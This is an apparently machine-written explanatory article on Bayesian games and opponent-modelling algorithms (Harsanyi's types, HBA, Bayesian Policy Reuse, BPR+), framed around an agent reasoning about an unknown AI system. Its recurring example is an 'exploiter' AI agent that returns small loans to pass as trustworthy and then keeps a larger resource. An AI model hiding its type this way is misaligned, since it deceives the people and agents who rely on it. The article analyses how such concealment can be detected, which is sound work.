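# Modelling an unknown AI system's goals and capabilities as a Bayesian game

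## How a Bayesian game represents what one agent does not know about another

A Bayesian game models a situation in which at least one participant does not know what another wants, believes or can do. It represents this uncertainty as a list of types the other participant might be, with a probability for each. The economist John Harsanyi set out the model in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967–68). He developed it partly for arms control, where a negotiator is unsure of the other side's capabilities and intentions.

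Someone dealing with an unfamiliar AI system doesn't know whether it pursues what its developer intended, or whether it is more or less capable than its test results suggest. An AI system that has to work with people or other AI systems faces the same uncertainty about them. Game theorists call both cases incomplete information, meaning that some player does not know another player's type. The literature often calls the other agent the opponent, even when the two are partners.

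### The parts of the game

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the terms of game theory with those of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and reward. It defines a Bayesian game by five ingredients: players, actions, types, a prior and payoffs. A small example can illustrate all five. Agent A has a resource, such as computing time, and may share it with an AI agent it has never dealt with.

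The players are A and the AI agent. A can share or withhold. If A shares, the AI agent can return the favour or keep everything. A player's type is the private information about that player that bears on the game. Here the AI agent has two possible types: a reciprocator, which prefers to return favours, and an exploiter, which prefers to keep what it gets. A has only one type, since A has no relevant private information. The prior is a probability distribution over the combinations of types before anyone has acted. In this game it is determined by one number, the probability p that the AI agent is a reciprocator. Payoffs depend on the actions and, in general, on the types. A gets 3 from sharing with an agent that returns the favour, −2 from sharing with one that does not, and 0 from withholding.

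A strategy in such a game is a plan that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each type the player might have. For example, "return if a reciprocator, keep if an exploiter" is a strategy of the AI agent. The AI agent knows its own type and will use only one part of the plan, but the other parts matter to A, who does not know which part applies.

A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every type of every player does best given its beliefs and the strategies of the others. With two players i and j, a player i of type θᵢ picks the action aᵢ that gives the highest value of

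Σ P(θⱼ | θᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, πⱼ(θⱼ), θᵢ, θⱼ)

where the sum runs over the possible types θⱼ of the other player, πⱼ(θⱼ) is what that type does under its plan, uᵢ is i's payoff, and P(θⱼ | θᵢ) is the probability of θⱼ in the eyes of a player whose own type is θᵢ. That last term matters when types tend to go together. A developer whose own system turns out unexpectedly strong has some reason to think that its rivals' systems are strong too.

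In the sharing game, A expects 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 from sharing and 0 from withholding, so A shares when p is at least 0.4. Sharing is worth 0.5 to A at p = 0.5 and −0.5 at p = 0.3. The threshold depends on the stakes. If A could lose 12 to an exploiter instead of 2, A would share only if p were at least 0.8.

The AI agent in this example doesn't need to reason about A, because each type prefers one action once it holds the resource. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which each side has to reason about the other. A firm considers entering a market, and the incumbent must decide whether to fight or accommodate it without knowing whether the entrant is strong (probability 0.6) or weak (0.4). A strong entrant gets 1 if the incumbent fights and 3 if it accommodates, while a weak entrant gets −2 and 2 respectively. The incumbent gets −1 from fighting a strong entrant, 2 from fighting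 a weak one, and 1 from accommodating either. If both types enter, the incumbent's expected payoff is 0.6(−1) + 0.4(2) = 0.2 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. It therefore accommodates, which makes entering the right choice for the weak entrant too.

The weak firm profits because enough entrants are strong. If fewer than one in three were strong, the incumbent would fight when both types entered, and a weak firm that expected a fight would stay out. Only the proportions have to change for this to happen. Garrido-Merchán compares this to machine learning, where an agent that trains against a population of partners adapts to the mixture, so a different mixture produces a different policy even if each partner behaves as before.

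### Harsanyi's chance move

Until the 1960s, game theory dealt almost entirely with games of complete information, in which every player knows the rules and everyone's payoffs. Harsanyi attributed the lack of work on games of incomplete information to a regress of beliefs. If player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, player 1's choice depends on what he expects those payoffs to be. It also depends on what he thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, on what he thinks player 2 thinks he expects, and so on. These beliefs about beliefs matter because each player's best move depends on the other's move, which depends on what the other believes. Writing down each layer separately would require a probability distribution over payoffs, then a distribution over such distributions, and so on without end.

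Harsanyi got round this by treating ignorance of the rules as ignorance of how an earlier chance move came out. Before play begins, a lottery draws a type for every player. Each player sees only his own type, but all of them know the odds. They are then like poker players who cannot see each other's hands. Game theorists call this imperfect information, and they already had methods for it.

His own example is a price war between two firms that do not know each other's costs or finances. Two of the lottery's four chance events determine the firms' costs and finances, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm observes the two events that concern itself and knows the joint probability distribution of all four. A firm's type therefore includes what it knows about its rival. Its beliefs about the rival's beliefs, and all higher levels of belief, follow from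 the joint distribution by conditional probability. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, says that a type fixes a player's "tastes and thoughts". Zamir (2009), in *Bayesian Games*, uses "type" only for a full description of a player's beliefs about the facts that affect payoffs, about the other players' beliefs, and so on. The wider usage, in which a type can also cover goals and abilities, is more useful for AI systems.

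The lottery is hypothetical. Harsanyi suggested picturing each player as a random draw from a population of possible players with different attributes. For an AI agent, the population could be the systems that different developers and training runs might have produced, of which A meets one. The lottery can represent the real game because a Bayesian player is assumed to treat his subjective probabilities exactly as he would treat known odds of the same size. He will therefore make the same choice in both whenever the probabilities match.

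The common prior assumption holds that all players' beliefs come from one distribution that they all know, so their beliefs differ only because their private information differs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi showed that this distribution is essentially unique if it exists. But it may not exist if two players simply disagree about the odds. For that case, he pointed to a construction by the economist Reinhard Selten that treats every possible type as a separate player with its own beliefs.

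The assumption was controversial from the start. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) reports, from a conversation with Selten, that the dispute was over whether players could know the true distribution of types in advance. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) goes further and calls Harsanyi's setting unfeasible for systems in which agents interact with unknown agents. The objection is strong when the unknown agent is a new kind of AI system, because there is no record of earlier draws from which to estimate the odds. It is weaker for some uses of the model, such as the sharing game, where A needs only its own estimate of p. A common prior becomes necessary when A wants to predict an opponent that is itself reasoning about A's beliefs.

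### Reward function, capability or behaviour

Garrido-Merchán's examples of information that might be private to an AI agent are its capability, its goal and its system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives from whoever deploys it). A modeller has to decide which kind of private information the game's types represent, because this determines what the game can predict.

If a type is a reward function, it ranks outcomes, and the modeller predicts behaviour by assuming that the agent is good at pursuing the outcomes ranked highest. A modeller who knows the agent's goal can then predict what it will do in situations that have never come up. The weakness is the assumption of competence, since a clumsy agent with one goal can act just like a skilled agent with another.

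A type can also be a level of capability or rationality. Harsanyi argued that a strategy unavailable to a player is equivalent to an available one with a payoff so low that the player would never use it. Uncertainty about what an opponent can do can therefore be modelled as uncertainty about its payoffs. For example, an army that does not know how many guns its enemy has can treat this as uncertainty about whether the enemy can fire a thousand guns, or about how much damage it would do by firing half of its guns. This method can represent missing resources and skills, but it is less useful for poor reasoning, because every type in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium still chooses its best available action. To represent an agent that makes mistakes, the modeller has to build the mistakes into the type.

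Albrecht and colleagues define a type as a complete behaviour, a "blackbox" programme that takes in the history of the interaction so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. This stays close to Harsanyi's formulation, since, as they point out, his types could govern a player's strategy as well as its payoffs. They doubt that one can justify assuming perfect rationality in an agent about which one knows nothing, and they want to direct a single agent rather than prescribe equilibrium play to everybody. Their types can be any sort of programme, including one that learns during the interaction. Because the probabilities can vary continuously, there are uncountably many possible behaviours, so the modeller works with a finite or countable selection of hypothesised types.

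Suppose A has shared the resource and got nothing back. If types are reward functions, the agent probably preferred to keep the resource, and under the model a large enough penalty would change what it does. If types are levels of capability, the agent may have tried to return the favour and failed, in which case a penalty would achieve nothing but an easier task might help. If types are behaviours, A looks for programmes on the list that keep the resource at this point, such as one that returns every second favour, and uses them to predict the agent's next move. But A learns little about what the agent would do under different stakes unless the programme takes the stakes as an input.

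A modeller can combine the readings, at the cost of a longer list: two goals and three levels of capability already make six types.

### When the exploiter can imitate a reciprocator

An opponent with its own goal may have reason to hide its type. Garrido-Merchán notes that this does not arise in single-agent problems, because there is no other agent to hide anything from.

Suppose A can watch a trial before deciding whether to share. A third party lends the AI agent something worth 1 to it, and A sees whether the agent returns the loan. A reciprocator has a fixed behaviour and always returns it. An exploiter plans ahead. If it keeps the loan, it gains 1 but reveals its type, and A will withhold. If it returns the loan and A then shares, it keeps A's resource, which is worth 4 to it. A's payoffs are the same as before.

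Bayes–Nash equilibrium is too weak for a game with several moves because it can allow threats that a player would not carry out when the time came. The usual remedy is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires that play be optimal at each point given the player's beliefs there, and that beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Both sides must now know the prior p, because the exploiter must anticipate how A will react.

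When p = 0.5, the exploiter returns the loan, since 4 is more than 1. Both types act alike, so this is a pooling equilibrium, and A learns nothing from the trial. The posterior, A's probability after seeing the loan returned, is still 0.5. A shares and has an expected payoff of 0.5, just as without the trial. Neither type keeps the loan in this equilibrium, so using Bayes' rule to work out what A should believe after seeing a loan kept would mean dividing by zero. The definition doesn't specify that belief, so the modeller must choose it. Here the choice is easy because reciprocators never keep loans, so A should believe that an agent that keeps one is an exploiter.

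If the loan is instead worth 5, keeping it is better for the exploiter than anything it could later get from A, so only reciprocators give it back. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because A can infer the agent's type from its behaviour. A then shares only with reciprocators and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the larger loan makes the trial worth 1 to A. Garrido-Merchán states the general condition, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. Types separate when sending the signal lowers the low type's payoff so much more than the high type's that the low type would be worse off imitating the high type. An assurance from the AI agent that it is a reciprocator would fail this condition, because an exploiter can give the same assurance without lowering its payoff.

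If the loan is again worth 1 and p is 0.2, exploiters return it only some of the time in equilibrium. If they always returned it, A's posterior would stay at 0.2, A would withhold, and the exploiters would have given up the loan for nothing. If they never returned it, a returned loan would prove that the other agent was not an exploiter, so any exploiter would want to return it too. In equilibrium, exploiters return the loan with probability 3/8, which brings A's posterior after a return to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 3/8) = 0.4, where A is indifferent between sharing and withholding. A then shares with probability 1/4, which gives an exploiter an average of 1 whether or not it returns the loan. A's confidence has doubled, but its expected gain from sharing is still 0.

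A can use this method to decide when to share, to work out how much a test is worth, and to recognise when good behaviour is no evidence. These results all depend on A's list of two possible types. Bayes' rule only moves probability between types already on the list, so a true type missing from it gets none, whether A left it off or nobody has conceived of it. Harsanyi's construction has the same limit, because he took each player's set of strategies to be all those that at least one player thinks conceivable. This leaves open how much an agent can learn about an unknown AI system this way, and how much it decided in advance when it drew up the list.

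## Updating beliefs about an agent's type as it acts

In the trial with the loan, A saw the AI agent act once. If they interact over many rounds, A can update its probabilities after each action and use them to plan. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a standard algorithm for this, called Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It is designed for an agent that must work with others without prior agreement on roles, signals or protocols. The name combines Harsanyi's equilibrium with the mathematician Richard Bellman's rule for planning over several steps.

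### How the algorithm chooses an action

HBA starts with a list of hypothesised types, here complete behaviours, and a prior probability for each. An expert can write the list, or software can generate it from the rules of the game or from records of past interactions. After each round, HBA computes the posterior of every type θ:

Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) · P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) · P(θ′)

H is the history, P(θ) is the prior, and L(H | θ) is the likelihood, a score for how well type θ accounts for the history. The sum is over all listed types. With several other agents, HBA does this for each one separately and multiplies the results.

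The second step is planning. With one opponent j, the value of taking action aᵢ after history H is

E(aᵢ | H) = Σ Pr(θ | H) · πⱼ(aⱼ | H, θ) · Q(aᵢ, aⱼ | H)

Q(aᵢ, aⱼ | H) = uᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + γ · max E(aᵢ′ | H′)

The sum runs over all types θ and all the opponent's actions aⱼ, and πⱼ(aⱼ | H, θ) is the probability that type θ takes action aⱼ. The payoff in the current round is uᵢ, H′ is the history with this round added, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later payoffs. If the environment can change from round to round, Q also averages over its possible next states. The first formula is one player's part of the Bayes–Nash condition, with the posterior in place of a known distribution of types. The second is Bellman's rule that an action is worth its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation. HBA takes the action with the highest E.

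In another version of the sharing game, A loses 7 when the AI agent keeps the resource and gains 3 when it returns the favour. A now thinks the agent is either a steady type, which returns favours with probability 0.9, or an erratic type, which returns them with probability 0.5. With equal priors, A expects a favour back with probability 0.7, so sharing once has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, no better than withholding.

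If a second round follows, sharing in the first is better. If the favour is returned, A's probability for the steady type rises to 0.64, and sharing again is worth 0.57. If it isn't, the probability falls to 0.17, so A withholds and gets 0. Without discounting, sharing in the first round is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.4, all of which comes from what A learns.

A plan can include this gain only if it weighs each future round by the belief A would hold by then. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original formula weighs all future rounds by the current posterior, which gives sharing a value of 0 in this example. Albrecht and colleagues later changed it to the form above, which recomputes the posterior along every imagined history. With this change, HBA needs no separate rule for when to experiment, as long as the true type is on its list.

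### Multiplying or adding the evidence

The product form of the likelihood L, which is standard in Bayesian games, multiplies the probabilities of the opponent's past actions under a given type, while the sum form adds them.

Suppose the AI agent cooperates twice by returning a favour and then defects by keeping the resource. The product form gives the steady type a score of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the erratic type 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the steady type's posterior is 0.39. The sum form gives them 1.9 and 1.5, so the steady type's posterior is 0.56. The defection counts heavily in the product because it multiplies the steady type's score by 0.1, whereas in the sum it adds 0.1 instead of the 0.9 that a cooperation would have added. At these stakes, the choice of form decides what A does next, because A expects −0.43 from sharing again under the product and 0.24 under the sum.

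The product is the right form when the opponent keeps one type throughout. Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the true type is on the list and every listed type has a positive prior, HBA's predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. Their proof extends a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to environments that change state. In the example, the steady type's posterior would tend to 1 if the agent were steady.

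Correct predictions don't always identify the type, however. In one of their examples, the opponent cooperates whenever HBA cooperated in the round before. After HBA defects, the opponent switches to permanent defection with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. As long as HBA cooperates, the two types act alike and the posterior doesn't change. Even a defection that triggers permanent retaliation leaves some doubt, because both types can react that way. A can therefore predict an AI agent perfectly under present conditions and still not know how it would respond to provocation.

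The product form fails when the opponent changes type during play. Suppose one type always plays X, another always plays Y, and a coin toss before each round decides which type the opponent is. Once both actions have occurred, each type gives probability zero to one of them, so both products are zero and the posterior is undefined. The sum form converges to the correct probabilities, one half for each type.

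But the sum posterior can fail to identify an agent that never changes type. If the AI agent is steady, the steady type's score grows by 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 per round on average and the erratic type's by 0.5, so the posterior probability of the steady type settles at 0.82/1.32 = 0.62 however long A watches. The sum posterior is certain to find the true distribution if the average overlap and average stochasticity over the history both go to zero. Overlap measures how much different types predict the same actions, and stochasticity measures how random the types' choices are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example, overlap stays at about 0.66 and stochasticity at about 0.6.

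Albrecht and colleagues argue that both conditions are practical. They say that learning agents usually randomise less once they have finished exploring, and that a designer can leave out near-duplicate types, which add computation without changing the plan much. The second argument is weak for an unknown AI system, because an exploiter that imitates a reciprocator overlaps with it almost completely until the stakes are high enough. Leaving out one of these types would hide the risk that A most needs to consider.

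When several agents' types are correlated, A needs another form of posterior. Suppose that two other agents switch between the X type and the Y type but are never the same type at once. The sum posterior is computed for each agent separately, so it eventually gives all four combinations a probability of 0.25, although two of them never occur. The correlated posterior is computed for whole combinations, by multiplying the agents' probabilities within each round and then adding these products across rounds. It converges under the same conditions as the sum posterior, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With five agents and ten possible types for each, A would track 50 entries if it treated the agents separately and 100,000 if it tracked combinations.

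### Playing against people who change their minds

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested a version of the sum on visitors to a public science exhibition in London in 2012. They guessed that people would switch between several simple behaviours, so they gave recent rounds more weight and ignored anything more than six rounds old. The 427 participants were aged 9 to 72. Of these, 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and the other 241 played Rock-Paper-Scissors. Everyone played one 20-round match against HBA and one against a rival algorithm that learned action frequencies, without knowing which was which.

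HBA had five types for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including one that always cooperates and one that copies the other player's last move. In over 28% of its matches, HBA and the human both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. The rival algorithm never achieved this. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy say HBA could plan moves that steered people towards cooperation because its types predicted how people would react to those moves, including in situations that hadn't yet come up. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA's winning rate was 53.71% and the rival's was 43.98%, which they attribute to HBA recognising changes in behaviour faster.

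HBA's average payoff was no higher than the rival's in either game, so the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma went to the pair rather than to HBA. The evidence that people switch types is also indirect. According to HBA's posteriors, players went through 8.25 types in a match of Rock-Paper-Scissors and kept each for about two and a half rounds. A person with one complicated strategy that wasn't on the list could produce the same pattern.

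### Finishing a task with the wrong types

All these convergence results assume that the true type is on the list. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also ran simulations in which it wasn't. HBA and two other agents collected food on a grid, and some items were too heavy for one agent to lift. The others followed simple rules with a limited field of vision or used learning algorithms, while HBA's list had only rule-followers with unlimited vision. HBA still completed 83% of the tasks, against 73–75% for three alternative learning algorithms. In completed tasks, its payoff per step was more than double theirs with the product posterior and more than triple with the time-weighted sum. But its beliefs were often wrong, and it frequently mistook a learning agent for one that walked to the nearest food. Human players completed every task and outperformed even a version of HBA that had the correct types.

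A wrong list may do no harm, or it may stop HBA from ever finishing its task, depending on the actions it leads to. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the opponent alternates left, right, left, right, and HBA has to match the opponent's move once. If the list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", each type is wrong about half the time, but both predict "right" for the second move, so HBA matches it and finishes. If the only type on the list is "right, left, right, left", HBA picks the opposite of the opponent's move every time and never finishes, although it always predicts success on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it can keep HBA in such a loop.

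To find out when a wrong list of types is good enough, they compare ordinary HBA with an ideal version that always knows everyone's type. Both get a payoff of 1 for completing the task and nothing before that. They prove four guarantees, each under its own condition, and the first three also require that the list isn't critical.

| What holds for the ordinary version | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
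| It has some chance of finishing if the ideal version has | It takes only actions that could really lead to completion |
| It is certain to finish if the ideal version is | It enters only states that the ideal version might enter |
| It is as likely to finish as the ideal version (without discounting) | It takes only actions that the ideal version might take |
| It is as likely to finish within any given number of steps | Both versions move between matching states with the same probabilities |

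Every entry in the list can therefore be false as long as the list leads to suitable actions. Computer scientists call the last condition a probabilistic bisimulation, and existing software can check for it. But the check needs the true types for comparison, and nobody knows those for an unknown AI agent. The guarantees also cover only whether and when the task gets done, so they don't limit what A might lose along the way.

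During play, the posterior alone cannot show that the list of types is wrong, because it only compares the listed types with one another. A probability near 1 may just mean that the alternatives fitted worse. Albrecht and colleagues add a statistical test, which simulates what a type would have done and rejects the type if the observed actions look too different. With a suitable scoring rule, the test was almost always right about opponents that ignored HBA's moves. It was less reliable at rejecting wrong types when the opponent adapted, because the wrong type and the true one could differ only in their reactions to moves that had not occurred in the game.

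If no listed type fits, HBA can end up choosing at random. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *E-HBA*, propose a fallback that mixes HBA's forecast of each available policy's payoff with the payoff that policy has produced so far. The weight on the forecast depends on how well the types have predicted the opponent. They concede that their measure of fit gives a perfect score to a type that assigns every action the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

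### What the prior changes

*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) examined whether the prior matters when a few observations may overturn it. It used 78 repeated games, a standard set of two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. In every play, HBA's list of types held the opponent's true type and nine randomly generated ones. The study compared ten ways of setting the prior and ran each game ten times against each of three opponents. One opponent was an automatically generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The other two tried to learn HBA's behaviour over 10,000 rounds.

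HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within twenty. The prior still significantly affected its long-term payoffs against all three opponents, because different priors can lead HBA to make different opening moves. The opponent adapts to those moves, and play can settle into a different pattern that continues after HBA has identified the true type.

The prior's effect depends on how many rounds ahead HBA plans. With a short horizon, HBA may make the same opening moves under every prior, because the types differ only in what they do later. A longer horizon takes those differences into account, so the prior starts to influence the opening and a poor prior can do more harm. With a long enough horizon, the effect shrinks again, because HBA can detect a bad opening and steer play towards something better.

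Some priors did consistently better than treating all types as equally likely. One makes each type's probability proportional to the tenth power of the total payoff HBA could earn against it over the first five rounds. A type that offers HBA 10% more than another therefore starts with 2.6 times its probability. This prior tended to raise HBA's payoffs, while a similar one based on the opponent's payoffs tended to raise the opponent's payoffs and the joint total. A prior that favoured a random half of the types had no consistent effect.

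Albrecht and colleagues compare these priors, which don't estimate how likely each type is, to optimism under uncertainty. HBA starts by acting as if the other agent's type is favourable, and corrects itself if it isn't. That worked in games where HBA could lose at most three points in a bad round and the true type was always among those it considered. It would be a poor way to choose a prior for an AI agent that could do lasting damage in the first round.

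### Larger type spaces and nested beliefs

The computation needed for exact planning grows quickly with the number of rounds. If two agents have two actions each, ten rounds allow about a million joint histories and twenty rounds about a trillion. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes a method that needs less computation, developed by Samuel Barrett and colleagues in 2011. It uses tree search, which estimates an action's value from many simulated continuations. Each simulation draws a type for every other agent from the current belief and treats those types as correct. In a grid game of pursuit, the method performed well even when the list of types lacked the true ones, provided it contained similar ones.

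Types can also have continuous parameters. The steady and erratic types are one behaviour with two settings of the probability of returning a favour, and the agent's true probability might be 0.8. Albrecht and Stone (2019), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, keep a separate parameter estimate for each type and revise only some of the estimates after each observation. In their experiments, revising a single type's estimate each time could be enough for good performance.

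A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its environment. In an interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, the agent is also uncertain about the other agents' types and actions, and those types can include beliefs about the first agent. HBA would recognise an exploiter that returns small loans to win A's trust only if somebody had put that behaviour on the list. An interactive POMDP can derive the behaviour by computing what an exploiter would do given its beliefs about how A will react.

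To do so, A has to solve the other agent's planning problem for each belief that agent might hold, and those beliefs may include beliefs about A's beliefs. Harsanyi wanted to avoid this regress, and in practice modellers cut it off after a few levels. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call the available solution methods infeasible for most problems. Interactive POMDPs also generally assume that types stay fixed, whereas HBA with a sum posterior allows them to change.

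### Language models inferring an opponent's type

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can make these inferences when they play games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) traces their difficulties to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. One of its prompts lists the rounds so far, then says the opponent is one of two types. The first plays action A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Bayes' rule provides a benchmark. With equal priors, five A's in eight rounds would give the second type a probability of 0.89. The model has to reply with a single letter, so it cannot write out the calculation in its answer.

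Xie and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against algorithms with explicit rules for updating beliefs. The models predicted their opponent better when the prompt included its type and parameter settings than when they had to infer these from the history of play. Fine-tuning improved play in several settings, but problems with prediction and belief tracking remained. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also made better predictions and choices when given correct beliefs about the opponent. Its forecasts from the history did not consistently improve when it reported its beliefs in more depth or kept its own memory.

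In HBA's terms, GPT-5.4 was better at planning with a posterior than at computing one. A developer could therefore have ordinary code compute the posterior and pass it to the language model, but someone would still have to write the list of types.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes a more optimistic argument, treating a language model's predictions as if they came from Bayesian updating. It assumes, much as Kalai and Lehrer did, that the model never gives probability zero to something that can happen. This assumption is fairly mild, but convergence theorems of this kind guarantee accurate predictions only in the long run and don't specify how many rounds that takes. The evidence it cites for Bayesian behaviour in language models also comes from repeated, stationary settings, whereas the opponents in the hide-and-seek games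 kept updating their own beliefs.

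## Recognising which known policy an opponent is playing

HBA plans every move by predicting what each type on its list would do next, which takes a lot of computation. An agent that has met similar opponents before can often avoid this by preparing a good response to each of them in advance, so that during play it only has to recognise which one it is facing. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a method for this, called BPR, for encounters too brief for learning from scratch. One example is a museum display that has to adjust to each visitor before the visitor loses patience. The paper discusses tasks instead of opponents, but playing against an opponent with a fixed policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions) is a task in the paper's sense.

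### Choosing a response from past returns

BPR starts with a library of responses, each a policy that the agent follows for a whole episode, such as one match. The agent tries every response against every known opponent beforehand to build a performance model, which gives the distribution of returns, or total payoffs per episode, for each pair. During the encounter it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each known opponent. It updates this belief in the same way as HBA's product posterior, but uses one return per episode as evidence instead of the opponent's individual moves.

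Suppose response 1 wins 90% of its games against opponent A and 30% against opponent B. The agent thinks A and B are equally likely, plays response 1 and loses. A loss has probability 0.1 against A and 0.7 against B, so the probability that the opponent is A falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 12.5%. A win would have raised it to 75%.

The library also holds response 2, which wins 40% of its games against A and 80% against B. After the loss, the agent expects to win 75% of the time with response 2 and 37.5% with response 1, so it switches to response 2. It can switch without having tried response 2 on this opponent because the performance model links the results of different responses.

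Both responses have an expected win rate of 60% in the first game, but response 1 is the better opening because the agent learns more from its result about which policy the opponent is playing. If the agent opens with response 1, it wins the second game with probability 0.75, whether it wins or loses the first. If it opens with response 2, the probability is 0.70 on average.

One of the selection rules that Rosman and colleagues tried, the knowledge gradient, takes this into account. It scores each response by its expected return plus the expected gain from better information multiplied by the number of episodes left. Their printed formula averages the possible posteriors before picking the best response. That average is just the current belief, so the gain would always be zero. The calculation has to pick the best response for each possible result and then average, as in the example.

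Another rule, expected improvement, picks the response most likely to beat the best return the agent currently expects. In a game with only wins and losses, this is the response with the highest chance of winning, so the rule ignores what a response could reveal about the opponent's policy. The rule can be more useful when returns vary widely.

Rosman and colleagues compared the rules in a simulated wildlife reserve, where a base station sends a drone to one of 68 places in each episode to look for poachers. Expected improvement converged fastest. The knowledge gradient took about 15 episodes, roughly a quarter of the number needed to try every place. A rule that usually picks the response that looks best, and sometimes a random one, had not converged after 50 episodes. BPR also converged faster than UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, because each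 episode changed UCB1's estimate for only one response.

BPR can use evidence other than the return. In a simulated telephone service with 20 kinds of caller, it did best when it could observe how each call unfolded and worst when it could observe only whether the call had succeeded, though it eventually found the right response in both cases.

An agent can handle an opponent outside its library if a known one is close enough. Rosman and colleagues show this with a golfing robot that has practised on holes 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards away and cannot measure the distance to a new one. On a 179-yard hole, its first shot went 35 yards too far. Its belief then shifted to the 170-yard hole, and it used the right club from the second shot on. But they assume that the known cases represent the possible ones well and the environment is "benign". An opponent with a reason to change or hide its policy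 can violate both assumptions.

### Opponents that switch, and opponents missing from the library

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) extends BPR to opponents that play one fixed policy for a while and then switch to another. Under ordinary BPR, the probability that the opponent is playing a given policy can fall to zero, and no later evidence can then raise it. The extended version, BPR+, keeps every probability above a small minimum.

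One test of BPR+ used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent could play three policies. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, Bully always defects, and Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. BPR+ recognised Bully in three rounds and reached the best possible reward against every policy in under five. A rival method, MDP-CL, also had models of the three policies but explored at random until one of them fitted. It took about 15 rounds against Bully and more than 20 against Pavlov. When the opponent switched from tit-for-tat to Bully, BPR+ adapted within three rounds, while MDP-CL took more than 30.

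The opposite switch is much harder to notice. The best response to Bully is to defect every time, and tit-for-tat responds to constant defection by defecting too. If Bully turns into tit-for-tat, the agent keeps seeing the same moves and getting the same reward of 1, although it could now get 3 by cooperating. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this shadowing. In a 100-round game with the switch in the middle, an agent that knew about the switch immediately would average 2.0 per round, but BPR+ averaged 0.99.

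The remedy is to keep making exploratory moves, more often when recent rewards have been low. This raised the average in that game to 1.67 but slightly lowered the reward against the other switching opponents, for example from 1.95 to 1.90 when tit-for-tat turned into Bully. Across all six possible switches, BPR+ averaged 2.23 with these extra moves and 2.15 without them. MDP-CL averaged 2.00, and WOLF-PHC, a learning algorithm that adjusts its policy gradually, averaged 1.60. An exploratory move against Bully loses only one point. With an AI agent that can do serious damage when somebody cooperates with it, the same remedy might do more harm than missing the switch.

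BPR+ can also add opponents to its library. It computes how probable the recent rewards were under each known policy. If the average stays below a threshold for all of them (0.8 over seven rounds in the experiments), it treats the opponent as new. It then plays exploratory moves, records how the opponent reacts in each situation, and computes the best response to that behaviour. It must also extend the performance model by simulating the old responses against the new opponent and the new response against the old opponents. Without those figures, the agent could not tell from later rewards whether the new opponent had come back.

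In one test, BPR+'s set of known opponent policies included tit-for-tat and Pavlov but not Bully, which appeared at round 100. BPR+ had learned a response to Bully by about round 160. When Bully returned at round 300, BPR+ selected that response after about three rounds.

*A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues, 2016) also reports average rewards against an opponent that changed policy at random every 200 rounds. BPR+ scored 2.24 when it was given all the policies in advance, where a player that always knew the current policy would have scored 2.53. When BPR+ started with an empty library, it scored 2.17, compared with 2.32 for such a player. BPR+ beat MDP-CL by 0.06 in both cases, a small but statistically significant difference.

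All this requires the opponent to keep the same policy while the agent learns. If Bully had stayed for only 30 rounds, BPR+ would have mixed the moves of two opponents and stored a response that suited neither. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes the same limitation in MDP-CL and in DriftER, which monitors changes in its own prediction error rate. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting switches against non-stationary opponents*, show that DriftER detects switches with high probability, but detecting a switch doesn't shorten the learning that follows. This would be a serious problem with a language model, because a new system prompt can give the same model a new policy, and the library might never contain the current one.

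### Different opponents, same return

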